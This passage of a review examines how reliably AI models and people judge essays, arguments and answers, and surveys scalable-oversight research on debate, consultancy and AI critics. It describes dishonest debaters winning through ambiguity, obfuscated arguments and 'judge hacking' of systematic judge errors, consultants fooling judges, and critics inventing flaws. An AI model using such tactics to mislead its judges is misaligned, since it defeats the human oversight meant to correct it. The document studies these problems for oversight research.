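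Calibration made more difference to pass marks. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays passed with the human scorers but failed with Nova Lite, the harshest of the cheaper models. Adjusting Nova Lite's scores by a constant cut these false fails to 10% but raised false passes from 1% to 16%, so about a quarter of the essays still got the wrong result.

Recalibrating on 100 essays also removed, on average, the 133-point drop between the two Sonnet versions. A developer who rescored the same 20 essays after each update would have had a good chance of noticing four of the five shifts. Detecting the fifth, a 19-point shift, would have taken about 100 essays.

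Developers can't simply reuse a calibration from one task for another. How harshly a model scored essays compared with people changed by as much as 0.84 standard deviations between the Brazilian and English essays, and by as much as 0.79 when one overall score replaced the five criteria on the same essays. A developer who wants to reward arguments would have to collect human scores for arguments, and would again have to decide whose scores to use.

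### Correct answers and human preferences

Newer models have improved much more at identifying correct answers than at predicting what people prefer. The table shows agreement (Cohen's kappa) from Norman and colleagues:

| Model | Year | Correct answers (JudgeBench) | Human preferences (MT-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 0.309 | 0.451 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2025 | 0.487 | 0.451 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2026 | 0.606 | 0.457 |
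| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 0.875 | 0.489 |

On MT-Bench, all 21 models had kappas between 0.376 and 0.511. No model could score close to 1, because the people who labeled MT-Bench don't fully agree with one another. The models matched the preferred answer in 79% to 85% of cases. Much of the gap between these percentages and the kappas may come from models and people disagreeing about which pairs are ties, since the percentages exclude pairs that people called ties and the kappas presumably include them. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but if the three labels (first answer, second answer, tie) were equally common, 85% raw agreement would still give a kappa of about 0.78.

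AI judges can match people closely when they have explicit rules to apply. In *SciIntBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 used a written rubric to judge whether AI responses followed norms of research integrity. They agreed with each other 96.3% of the time and with the human consensus about 91% of the time.

AI judges did much worse on legal reasoning, which is closer to ordinary argument. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) compared three AI judges with three people who had rated AI reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Each AI judge's scores had a correlation of only 0.16 to 0.33 with the people's average. Most of the human ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5, which leaves little variation to predict and lowers any correlation. The AI judges agreed on which of the study's three settings produced the best reasoning, so they may be useful for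 comparing whole systems.

A model can agree weakly with people even when people agree closely with each other. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), nine people scored 300 short answers, and their scores correlated with each other at 0.97 on average. Scores from two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, correlated with the human average at only 0.28 and 0.34, even though the models gave the same score in all three runs for 97% and 92% of the answers.

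### Debate speeches and short arguments

Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025), in *Debatable Intelligence*, tested AI models on 631 opening speeches on 76 debate topics, taken from the evaluation of IBM's Project Debater. Expert human debaters gave 152 of the speeches, and automatic systems produced the rest. Fifteen experienced raters scored each speech from 1 to 5 for how well it opened the case for its side.

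The researchers took pairs of people who had rated at least 50 of the same speeches, replaced one person in each pair with a model, and recalculated the pair's agreement. Several of the 23 models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, and Qwen-72B did slightly better. Models with fewer than 7 billion parameters did poorly, as did o3, one of OpenAI's strongest reasoning models at the time.

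The stronger models also gave lower ratings, mainly to machine-written speeches. Qwen-72B gave the human debaters about 4 on average, close to what people gave them. But it gave speeches by GPT-2, a language model from 2019, about 1.5, almost two points lower than people did.

The mixture of sources probably made the task easier. Speeches by GPT-2 and by expert debaters differ greatly, so a rater that only recognised who had written each speech could agree fairly well with people. A model in training produces many speeches of similar quality, and the reward has to distinguish between them. The study does not report agreement separately for speeches from the same source.

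Five of the best AI judges scored new speeches by GPT-4.1, and all five rated them above the human experts' speeches. The judges may have been rewarding presentation, because the human speeches were transcripts of spoken recordings, while GPT-4.1's had tidy paragraphs and a clear outline. No people rated the new speeches, and the judges had been shown to agree with people only on human speeches and on output from much older systems. That is weak evidence that they would agree with people on the speeches a developer would be training on.

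In an early version of this test on short arguments, Mirzakhmedova and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, two models from 2023, score the 304 Dagstuhl arguments on all 15 dimensions. PaLM 2's repeated ratings agreed with one another at an alpha of up to 0.99, compared with 0.40 among the human experts. When the prompt also asked for an explanation, its alpha fell to between 0.76 and 0.78.

The comparison between models and people used only arguments to which all three experts, or all three students, had given the same score. For the experts, that left between 53 and 136 arguments per dimension. Leaving out the arguments that divide people makes the task easier, but alpha was still at most 0.71. GPT-3.5 agreed with the experts less than chance would predict on local and global sufficiency, the same two dimensions on which Raters A and B disagree.

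Mirzakhmedova and colleagues also recommend adding AI ratings to human ones because this raised agreement. Adding five PaLM 2 ratings to those of the three experts raised alpha, the measure of agreement, from 0.40 to 0.50. But adding only one PaLM 2 rating lowered alpha to 0.37, and it took three to raise it above 0.40. The later PaLM 2 ratings agreed mainly with the earlier ones, so the increase doesn't mean that the combined scores were better.

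### Matching one person is a low bar

When people agree weakly, a model can match a typical person while tracking very little of what people's ratings have in common. If two people's ratings correlate at $\rho$, one person's ratings correlate with the average of a very large group at $\sqrt{\rho}$. Crowd workers rating the overall quality of the Dagstuhl arguments had an alpha of 0.14. Treating that as $\rho$ gives a correlation of 0.37 with the average, so a typical worker's ratings account for 14% of its variation.

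A model could match a typical crowd worker without understanding arguments at all. Length was the most useful type of feature in Wachsmuth and Werner's tests. If it correlated at 0.37 with the crowd's consensus, a program that only counted words would do as well as that worker.

The average of 25 crowd workers would correlate at about 0.9 with the consensus, but 25 runs of the word counter would still correlate at 0.37 because every run makes the same errors. Averaging wouldn't help any other AI rater whose errors repeat either, so a model that rates arguments as well as one person can't necessarily replace a panel of people.

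Some studies make the test even easier for the model by comparing it with the average of several people's ratings, while comparing each person with only one other. An average is easier to match because it is less noisy. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, found that this choice alone could make AI judges look better than people. On one question, two people's ratings correlated at 0.474, while the AI judges correlated with individual people at 0.418. The same judges correlated with the average of three people at 0.519.

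A fair test holds out one person and compares both that person and the model with the remaining raters. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) did this for three benchmarks in software engineering. The best model judges from the original studies all fell below the human baseline.

### Panels of AI judges

If the problem with one AI rater is that its errors repeat, a developer could use several different models. How much this helps depends on how far the models share their errors. Suppose each judge's scores correlate at $r_{JH}$ with a person's and at $r_{JJ}$ with another judge's. If the judges are otherwise interchangeable, the average of $k$ of them correlates with that person at

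$$r_k=\frac{r_{JH}\sqrt{k}}{\sqrt{1+(k-1)\,r_{JJ}}}$$

which approaches $r_{JH}/\sqrt{r_{JJ}}$ as the panel grows. The more the judges agree with one another, the sooner extra judges stop helping.

Mukherjee and colleagues measured these correlations for five models from different developers (DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4, Grok 4, Mistral Large 3 and Llama 3.3) on answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. The first three columns below are their results, and the last two are calculated with the formula. "Task quality" means whether an answer met checkable requirements.

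| | Two people | Two AI judges | AI judge and person | Unlimited AI panel and person | Unlimited human panel and person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language quality | 0.357 | 0.356 | 0.207 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Made-up content | 0.364 | 0.349 | 0.239 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Task quality | 0.474 | 0.530 | 0.418 | 0.57 | 0.69 |

On the first two questions, even an unlimited panel of such models would predict a person's rating only about as well as one other person does. The models agreed with each other as much as people did, but what they agreed on was partly different. The panel gets closer to the human limit on task quality, where the requirements can be checked. These are not the latest models, and they may judge Indian languages less well than English.

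Training on human ratings didn't remove the gap either. On a second collection of health advice, it raised the average correlation between three open models' ratings and people's from 0.08 to only 0.13.

Other studies of real panels found small gains or none. When Sternlicht and colleagues combined three weaker judges of debate speeches, the panel's correlation with human scores rose by about 5 points out of 100, but combining the stronger ones had no effect. In *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026), small models marked answers as right or wrong with the solution in front of them. A vote of three raised accuracy, already nearly 90%, by 0.06 percentage points, and letting the models discuss their verdicts lowered it.

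A vote among models can even do worse than the best model alone, because equal votes let two weaker judges overrule a stronger one. *AgentAbstain* (2026) used three models to judge how AI agents had responded to tasks, some of which they should have declined. GPT-5.4 alone matched the human majority 97.1% of the time, compared with 94.6% for a vote of GPT-5.4, GLM-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

Panels also raise the question of which models to include, since a judge may favour text by its relatives. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested this with large and small models from four open families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5), none of which judged its own answers. Comparing how a judge treats its own family and other families would be misleading, because a strong family deserves to win more often. By that measure Qwen looked heavily biased and Yi hardly at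 all. The researchers instead took each family's answers and compared the support they received from the related judge and from the other three:

| Family that wrote the answers | Support from related judge | Average support from other judges |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% |

Every judge favoured text from its own model family, by between 3.4 and 8.4 points before rounding. One likely reason is familiarity. Text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it, per word, and the effect shrank by 61% once the researchers accounted for this. If familiarity is the cause, a developer who trains a model using scores from a related judge may be rewarding it partly for writing like the judge.

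The order of the answers affected the results more than the choice of model families did. Swapping the answers reversed the winner in 55.4% of pairs, more than the 50% expected by chance. Changing which model families were on the panel altered 18.5% of the outcomes.

These older models were choosing which answer they preferred, and family bias may be weaker in newer models or on clearer questions. In *AgentAbstain*, GPT-5.4 gave GPT-5.5, a model from the same family, a score of 52.6%, which was between the scores GPT-5.5 received from Claude Haiku 4.5 (51.2%) and GLM-5 (55.2%).

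Some disagreement between models comes from how they weight a response's qualities, and a panel can't average it out like error. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), 21 AI judges compared pairs of responses that the researchers had chosen because the judges disagreed about the winner. The judges agreed on the winner 49.8% of the time, but on individual attributes of the responses 84.3% of the time. Many of them had apparently identified the same strengths and weaknesses but weighted them differently, as A and B could do with the death-penalty argument. A panel's vote would combine those weights in a mixture that nobody chose. A developer could instead ask the judges about each attribute separately and set the weights openly. Some disagreement would remain, because judges who picked different winners agreed only 64.2% of the time on factual accuracy and 66.0% on whether the final answer was correct.

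## Debate: what it needs from a judge and how human judges perform

Debate is meant to remove the need for a panel's pooled opinions about which text is better. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems by having them debate and rewarding a debater only if a human judge picks it as the winner. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they describe as an empirical question whose answer could vary by setting.

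### Narrowing a claim to one step

Their clearest example is counting prime numbers. Suppose a debater, Alice, says there are 26 primes up to 100. There are 25, but she has included 91. The judge doesn't want to check a hundred numbers, so Alice has to divide her total between the two halves of the range, and her opponent, Bob, picks the half he thinks is wrong. They repeat this until one number is left:

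| Range in dispute | Alice's count | How she divides it | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 26 | 15 up to 50, 11 above | 51–100 |
| 51–100 | 11 | 6 up to 75, 5 above | 76–100 |
| 76–100 | 5 | 2 up to 88, 3 above | 89–100 |
| 89–100 | 3 | 2 up to 94, 1 above | 89–94 |
| 89–94 | 2 | 2 up to 91, 0 above | 89–91 |
| 89–91 | 2 | 1 up to 90, 1 above | 91 |

The judge checks six additions and one number. Since 7 × 13 = 91, Alice loses. If a total is false, at least one of its halves must also be false, so she can't avoid losing by splitting it differently. If she had told the truth, Bob would have had no false half to pick. For primes up to a billion, about 30 splits would be enough.

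Irving and colleagues prove more generally that, if the debaters play perfectly, a judge who can do only quick calculations can settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can solve with limited memory, however long it takes. They call this an analogy, because human judges are not algorithms.

In their everyday example, Alice suggests Alaska for a holiday and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an express service takes two weeks. The judge then has to decide how long a passport takes, and can ignore most of what anyone might say about Alaska and Bali.

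For debate to lead a judge to the truth, four things have to be true:

- The question has a correct answer.
- An honest debater can expose a flaw in a false case.
- The judge can settle the narrow point that is finally in dispute.
- The judge's errors on such points do not favour the false side.

None of these four premises requires judges to agree on which speech is better. Raters A and B could give Alice's speeches completely different marks and still agree that 91 is not prime. Low agreement on argument quality is therefore an objection to debate only when its causes also undermine one of the premises.

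### Whether there is a correct answer

Even questions chosen for their clear answers can be arguable. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, held debates about reading-comprehension questions that earlier readers had all answered correctly. The debaters rated the official answer as completely arguable in 10% of cases and as wrong or probably wrong in another 3%.

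In that experiment, judges could handle an ambiguous question by guessing what its writer meant. When a person asks an AI system a question, there is no official answer. Michael and colleagues point out that the right reading then depends on the person's situation, values and reasons for asking, so the debaters would need to find these out. They also warn that a debater could talk someone into a framing of the question that leads to an answer against that person's interests.

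### Flaws that nobody can find

OpenAI ran debates between people in 2019, which Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*. According to AISI's summary, this work showed that dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous language or by making obfuscated arguments, whose flaws are too hard to find.

Ambiguity also caused trouble for argument raters. Debate may be able to remedy it through cross-examination, in which Bob can question a copy of Alice saved earlier in the debate. If she has quietly changed what she means by "sufficient", the copy's answer will differ from hers. Researchers can save a copy of an AI model but not of a person, so experiments with human debaters can only approximate this method, and Michael and colleagues left it out.

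Obfuscated arguments are harder to deal with. Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with a 100-step argument in which exactly one step is wrong, and neither debater can tell which. Bob may know that the conclusion is false, but if he challenges a step at random, he will pick a sound one 99 times in 100, and the judge will then side with Alice.

Bob had no such problem with the primes, because he could find the false half by counting, though a billion numbers would require a lot of counting. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) therefore defines a debate as successful only if the debater with the correct answer has a winning strategy that needs a limited amount of computation, whatever the opponent does.

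*Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras) changes Bob's job instead. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into steps. Bob, the estimator, gives each step a probability of being true, and Alice must then pick a probability that she thinks is too high or too low. In the 100-step example, Bob can give every step 99%, which is consistent with one step being false. Alice can't exploit these estimates unless she knows which step is false.

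Prover–estimator debate works only for stable arguments, whose conclusions don't change much when the probabilities of their steps change slightly. An honest debater could therefore struggle to defend a true claim that depends on every step in a long chain being correct. AISI says that researchers may be unable to prove stability in practice, and that the method still needs to be tested with human participants.

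### When the last step is a matter of value

Research on arguments gives some reason to think judges can settle a narrow factual point. Gretz and colleagues' raters agreed much more about which side an argument supported than about its quality, and the AI judges described earlier matched people best when they had explicit rules.

A debate about the death penalty would also narrow the question, but to a different kind of point. After Alice and Bob have argued over how often courts make mistakes and how much stricter standards of proof would help, they still have to decide how much risk is acceptable. Raters A and B disagree about that, and debate can't settle it, so the winner depends on which of them is the judge.

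The holiday example also involves taste, since Bali's warmth is an advantage only to someone who likes warm places. This is fine if the judge is the traveller, but no single judge has the same standing to decide whether a state may execute people.

Few experiments have tried debate on subjective questions. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) avoided them in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* because a debate might change judges' minds on such a question without showing that they were judging better. The exception they cite is a 2025 study by several of the same researchers, *AI debaters are more persuasive when arguing in alignment with their own beliefs*, which measured persuasion. It also found that when debaters spoke in turn, judges could be biased towards whoever spoke second.

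Some factual questions also can't be settled by checking a single step. Whether a drug is safe might depend on ten weak studies, four of which used the same patients. A debate can establish whether a particular study has a flaw, but the judge still has to decide how much weight to give the ten together. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) discuss such "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. They warn that debate may not work for these tasks because it has no good way to combine correlated evidence.

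### Errors that a debater can aim for

A dishonest debater can plan to exploit a judge's mistakes if they are systematic, but not if they are random. A debater who learns that the judge trusts confident claims, or always accepts a certain fallacy, can steer the argument toward that weakness. Researchers call this judge hacking. Because of it, a judge who is rarely wrong on ordinary questions may often be wrong in debates.

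*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) formalises this by assuming that people answer wrongly on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions drawn from a distribution $\mu$, and that nobody knows which ones. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, a judge would be right on at least 99% of questions from $\mu$. But debaters choose where a debate ends, and if they always ended it in the remaining 1%, the judge could be wrong every time. Bowkis and colleagues similarly argue that optimising AI-written research leaves behind the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

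As a defence, Irving suggests letting Bob, the debater trying to refute a claim, overrule the judge. Bob names a set of questions on which he thinks people are unreliable, covering no more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of $\mu$, and may replace the judge's answer to any of them. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win only with an argument that survives every set Bob could choose. An argument that depends on a single human judgment would fail, but one with several independent lines of support might survive.

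In a comment on the post, the researcher Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure $\varepsilon$ for questions with no ground truth to compare people's answers with. Irving replied that more experts and more time sometimes yield better answers to compare against. Failing that, developers could raise $\varepsilon$ until the method stopped being useful and then lower it slightly, which he admitted "isn't amazing". Dai also worried that the rule might be too strict, because the questions on any one topic are such a tiny share of all questions that Bob could perhaps overrule every answer that matters to Alice's case.

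AISI treats systematic human error as an open research problem and asks whether developers could reduce it by giving raters more time, letting them discuss their views first, or weighting their ratings by confidence. A shared tendency among raters counts as an error only if, as AISI assumes, outputs have a quality that someone could in theory know.

### The first successful experiments

Carro and colleagues recount two early studies, from 2022, which found that debates of one or two turns didn't help human judges answer hard questions about a text.

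Michael and colleagues had the first clear success with debate. They recruited 19 people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, who took turns as debaters and judges. The debaters had read a science-fiction story of about 28,000 characters that the judge had not. They could show the judge short quotations, which software verified. The judge decided when to end the debate.

Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, in which the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. Consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. Debates were about a third shorter than consultancies. With GPT-4 in place of the human debaters and consultants, accuracy was 78% in debate and 80% in consultancy, partly because GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges.

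In 46% of the roughly two dozen human debates that judges decided wrongly, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. The judge missed a clear argument in 38%, and the dishonest debater appealed to a false intuition of the judge's in 29%. Michael and colleagues expect more skilled honest debaters to find more of the evidence, but acknowledge that dishonest debaters would improve too.

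Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used language models as debaters on stories from the same collection. More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, whereas in consultancy, stronger consultants made them less accurate. Human judges did better than AI judges in every format.

Both experiments gave judges evidence they could trust. Irving and colleagues had said that debate needs this, since nobody can usefully debate how a hidden coin landed. The stories were also fiction, so judges had almost no opinion beforehand. Michael and colleagues note that they did not test cases where judges hold strong prior views, or political or ethical questions.

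### Judges who already have a view

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested judges who already had opinions about the subject. From 650 candidates they chose 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The judges decided whether specific claims were true, such as one about how well homemade masks block the virus, before and after a session with GPT-4o debaters or a GPT-4o consultant that could cite sources. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

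| | Debate, before → after | Consultancy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream judges | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical judges | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

The paper highlights that mainstream judges finished 15.2 points higher with debate than with consultancy, and sceptics 4.7 points higher, though the sceptics' gap was not significant. Debate helped both groups equally, by about 7 points. The gaps differed because consultancy made mainstream judges worse. When mainstream judges began with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, only 39.5% stayed right, compared with 60.9% of sceptics.

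Judges' confidence also matched the outcomes better after debate than after consultancy. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a judge's confidence and the outcome, so lower is better, and always answering "50% sure" would score 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy.

The study is a weaker test of prejudice than it seems, because sceptics were almost as accurate as mainstream judges before any session. Their general views had not made them much less accurate on these particular claims. Prior beliefs also affect how people rate arguments, and a harder test would use judges whose beliefs lead them to the wrong answer.

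### Judges who know which answer the AI prefers

A consultant who is wrong half the time is an easy baseline to beat, because a judge who trusts it is right only 50% of the time. In real use, judges will often know which answer the AI system favours, and that it is usually right. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested people in this position. Each of 192 participants answered four hard questions on law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban while consulting an older OpenAI model. They knew that the model was right most of the time, and it was right on three of the four questions. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers.

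People who saw both sides were right 73% of the time, and the others 69%. The difference in improvement between the groups was not significant, and always accepting the model's answer would have scored 75%. But people who saw both sides did better on the questions the model got wrong, where oversight matters. Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating.

In their next study, 106 people had about 20 minutes to research each of 48 questions online. Half also got a list of things to check, written by the model whose answers they were checking. Participants were right 73% of the time with the list and 74% without it. In both groups, research made people more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

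### Ten unfamiliar technologies

Carro and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments, with 507 participants. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten developments that most people know little about, such as quantum computers and mirror-image molecules. Each participant judged only one debate. Participants first said whether they thought the technology existed, which divided them into those with a true general belief and those with a false one. They then chose between two more specific statements, read three rounds of debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

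| | People | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| – true general belief | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| – false general belief | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate produced a significant overall gain, and consultancy produced none. After debate, 19 people switched from the wrong statement to the right one and four switched the other way. After consultancy, 16 switched to the right statement and 18 to the wrong one. Consultancy still raised average confidence by 16 points out of 100, compared with 10 for debate.

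The size of the gain is hard to interpret because the starting accuracy was low. People with a false general belief went from 20% to 44%, but a debate that only confused them would also have moved them towards 50%. Confusion would have pulled the other group down towards 50%, and that group instead improved, though only by a net four people. The final accuracies for debate and consultancy differ by 9 points, and groups of this size would differ by at least that much by chance about a quarter of the time. The pattern of changed answers is better evidence for debate than the final scores.

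Some participants answered a different question about the same technology after the debate. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit carried over, since they ended up about as accurate as the main group. But their accuracy of 58.4% was not significantly better than guessing, and the margin of error on the difference between the groups runs from −15 to +13 points.

These debates also gave judges little to check. In one about American policy on supersonic flight, one debater says that Concorde began passenger service in 1976, and the other denies that reliable supersonic aircraft existed. A judge who has heard of Concorde can settle that. Because judges were told not to look anything up, the others have to decide which debater sounds more believable. The experiment therefore shows that people can do somewhat better than before even when a debate doesn't end in a step they can verify.

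### Juries and discussion

A jury might be harder to hack than a single judge, because a debater would have to exploit an error that most jurors share. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Voudouris, Witte and Akata that argues this about diverse juries, and they tested several kinds of jury.

To study voting, after the experiments they sorted 216 people who had judged the same debates into 72 groups of three. Majority votes were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after. Weighting each vote by the judge's confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%, the latter being the highest final accuracy in the human experiments.

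Most of that gain came from the debate rather than the voting. Majority voting amplifies voters' tendency to be right or wrong. Across the three experiments that supplied the voters, individuals were right 48.5% of the time before the debate, so voting made the result slightly less accurate. After the debate they were right 58.6% of the time. Three independent judges with that accuracy would reach a correct majority about 63% of the time, almost exactly the observed rate. Weighting votes by confidence corrected only two more of the 72 groups.

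The make-up of the jury mattered more than the debate. After the debate, the majority vote was right in 83% of groups where most people had a true general belief and in 42% of groups where most people had a false one.

Discussing a debate did not significantly improve judges' accuracy in either of two experiments. In the first, 127 people judged a debate and then talked it over in small groups for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after the debate, which was not significant after correction for multiple tests, and was 62.2% after the discussion. During the discussion, six people switched to the right answer and seven switched away from it, but average confidence rose by five points. In the second, 105 people each discussed the debate with two AI models that argued for opposite sides. Accuracy rose from 50.5% to 54.3% after the debate and to 57.1% after the discussion,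 but neither increase was significant.

Carro and colleagues also assembled juries of AI judges, whose prompts gave each one a true or false general belief. The table shows how often a judge in the minority changed its answer during discussion:

| Panel | Minority judge with a true belief | Minority judge with a false belief |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.5% | 8.6% |
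| Three judges, mixed models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges, mixed models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In uniform panels, judges with true beliefs changed their minds more often than those with false beliefs, even though they were more confident. This might mean that falsehood was more persuasive, which would contradict the claim that debate relies on. It might also mean that models instructed to hold a belief stick to it more stubbornly when it is false. Mixed panels showed the opposite pattern, but only clearly with seven judges. The judges in those panels also had different personas, so the mixture of models may not be the cause. There is no comparable result for people because the human groups changed too few answers to show one.

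Single AI judges did not share the human judges' gain either. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading a debate, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop was not quite statistically significant. Both already knew most of the answers, so a debate had little room to raise their accuracy and much more room to lower it.

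## Critique and debate when the judge is a weaker model

An AI judge needs help most when it is weaker than the model it oversees and often can't find the answer alone.

A critique changes the judge's task from deciding whether a solution is good to deciding whether an objection is right. In an example from *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026), a small model had to add up the pictures that three children had drawn. It correctly worked out that they drew 5, 8 and 28, but gave the total as 31, and an AI judge nearly five times its size accepted the answer. If a critic had objected that 5 + 8 + 28 is 41, the judge would have had only one sum to check.

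Critiques help a weaker judge only if checking a critique is easier than judging the answer itself. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) call this a key assumption in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. It clearly holds in one of their test tasks, where a model must set variables to true or false so that every condition on a list is met. Finding such a combination can be hard, but a critique names one condition that the answer breaks, and anyone can check that condition. Objections to a piece of writing are seldom so clear-cut.

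### Agreement on whether a criticism has support

Peer reviews of scientific papers contain many such objections. In *Automatic Analysis of Substantiation in Scientific Peer Reviews*, Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023) had raters mark each judgment a reviewer made about a paper and any evidence given for it. One reviewer complained that a paper compared its method with too few others, and gave as evidence that the paper's baseline came from work on different tasks.

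In a pilot, 14 raters with two hours of training reached an alpha of 0.367. Three of the researchers then labelled 55 reviews and reached 0.657. That is well above the 0.443 among the Dagstuhl experts on overall quality, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable because the alpha for the reviews also measures agreement on where each marked passage begins and ends. Guo and colleagues conclude that a few experts are better than many novices for such work. But they also rewrote the guidelines and switched to different reviews after the pilot, so expertise may explain only part of the rise.

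These labels record whether a reviewer gave evidence, not whether the evidence was true. A critic that invented a flaw and supported it with a false detail would be labeled well substantiated. A judge has to decide whether the objection is right, and the study didn't measure how much people agree on that.

### Critics that find flaws and invent them

In early work, Saunders and colleagues trained language models to criticise summaries, and people who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws. When the summaries were deliberately misleading, people were also 50% more likely to find the intended flaw.

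The critic had to object to every summary, even a perfect one, so the researchers also trained the model to estimate whether a summary had any flaw and whether a critique was valid. The models seemed to detect some bad answers without being able to describe what was wrong with them, and larger models didn't clearly close this gap. Such a critic can flag an answer as wrong but can't give the judge anything to check.

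In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4 to criticise code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each one. The critic caught more of these bugs than paid human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each task. On naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred the model's critique to the human one 63% of the time.

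The critic also reported bugs that didn't exist. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but contained more invented ones and more trivial complaints. The researchers controlled this trade-off by generating 28 critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

$$r+\lambda k$$

where $r$ is a reward model's score, $k$ is the number of passages criticised and $\lambda$ is a setting. Raising $\lambda$ selects longer critiques. No setting removes the trade-off, but people who edited the model's critiques caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer false ones.

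The inserted bugs also helped raters agree about which critique was better, since raters had a description of the bug and could look for it in each critique. They agreed less about critiques of code without an inserted bug, and the resulting critics were worse.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported that training models to debate can make a judge more accurate. The judge in that study could not see the passage under discussion, so debaters could help by revealing what the passage said as well as by helping the judge reason about it.

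### Eight tests of weak judges

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) gave the judge the whole problem and the proposed answer. They tested five pairings of a stronger and a weaker model from the same developer. The stronger model wrote an answer, a second copy of it acted as a critic who was free to agree, and the weaker model decided whether the answer was correct. In the comparison condition, a form of consultancy, the stronger model defended its own answer without a critic. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2.

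The researchers measured macro-F1, the average of the F1 for identifying correct answers and the F1 for identifying wrong ones. A judge who approves everything scores badly on this measure even if most answers are correct. A reader objected that this might favour debate, because consultancy encourages judges to approve. In reply, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, published plain accuracy figures as well, and they also added three tests on mathematics:

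| Debater / judge | Task | Answer alone | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate | Accuracy gain, debate over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | .661 | .692 | .846 | .833 | +7.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | .719 | .766 | .896 | .906 | +10.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | .621 | .615 | .761 | .773 | +10.9 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | .789 | .777 | .773 | .791 | +1.3 |
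| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | .729 | .741 | .752 | .739 | +0.6 |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Maths | .641 | .535 | .709 | .690 | +2.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Maths | .750 | .682 | .727 | .746 | +5.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Maths | .625 | .541 | .625 | .575 | +1.5 |

Debate raised macro-F1 over consultancy by 14.0, 14.0 and 15.7 points in the first three of the original five pairings and had no significant effect in the other two. The result for the larger Qwen pair depends partly on the wording of the judge's prompt. A simpler prompt improved consultancy's score and reduced debate's gain to 7.3 points.

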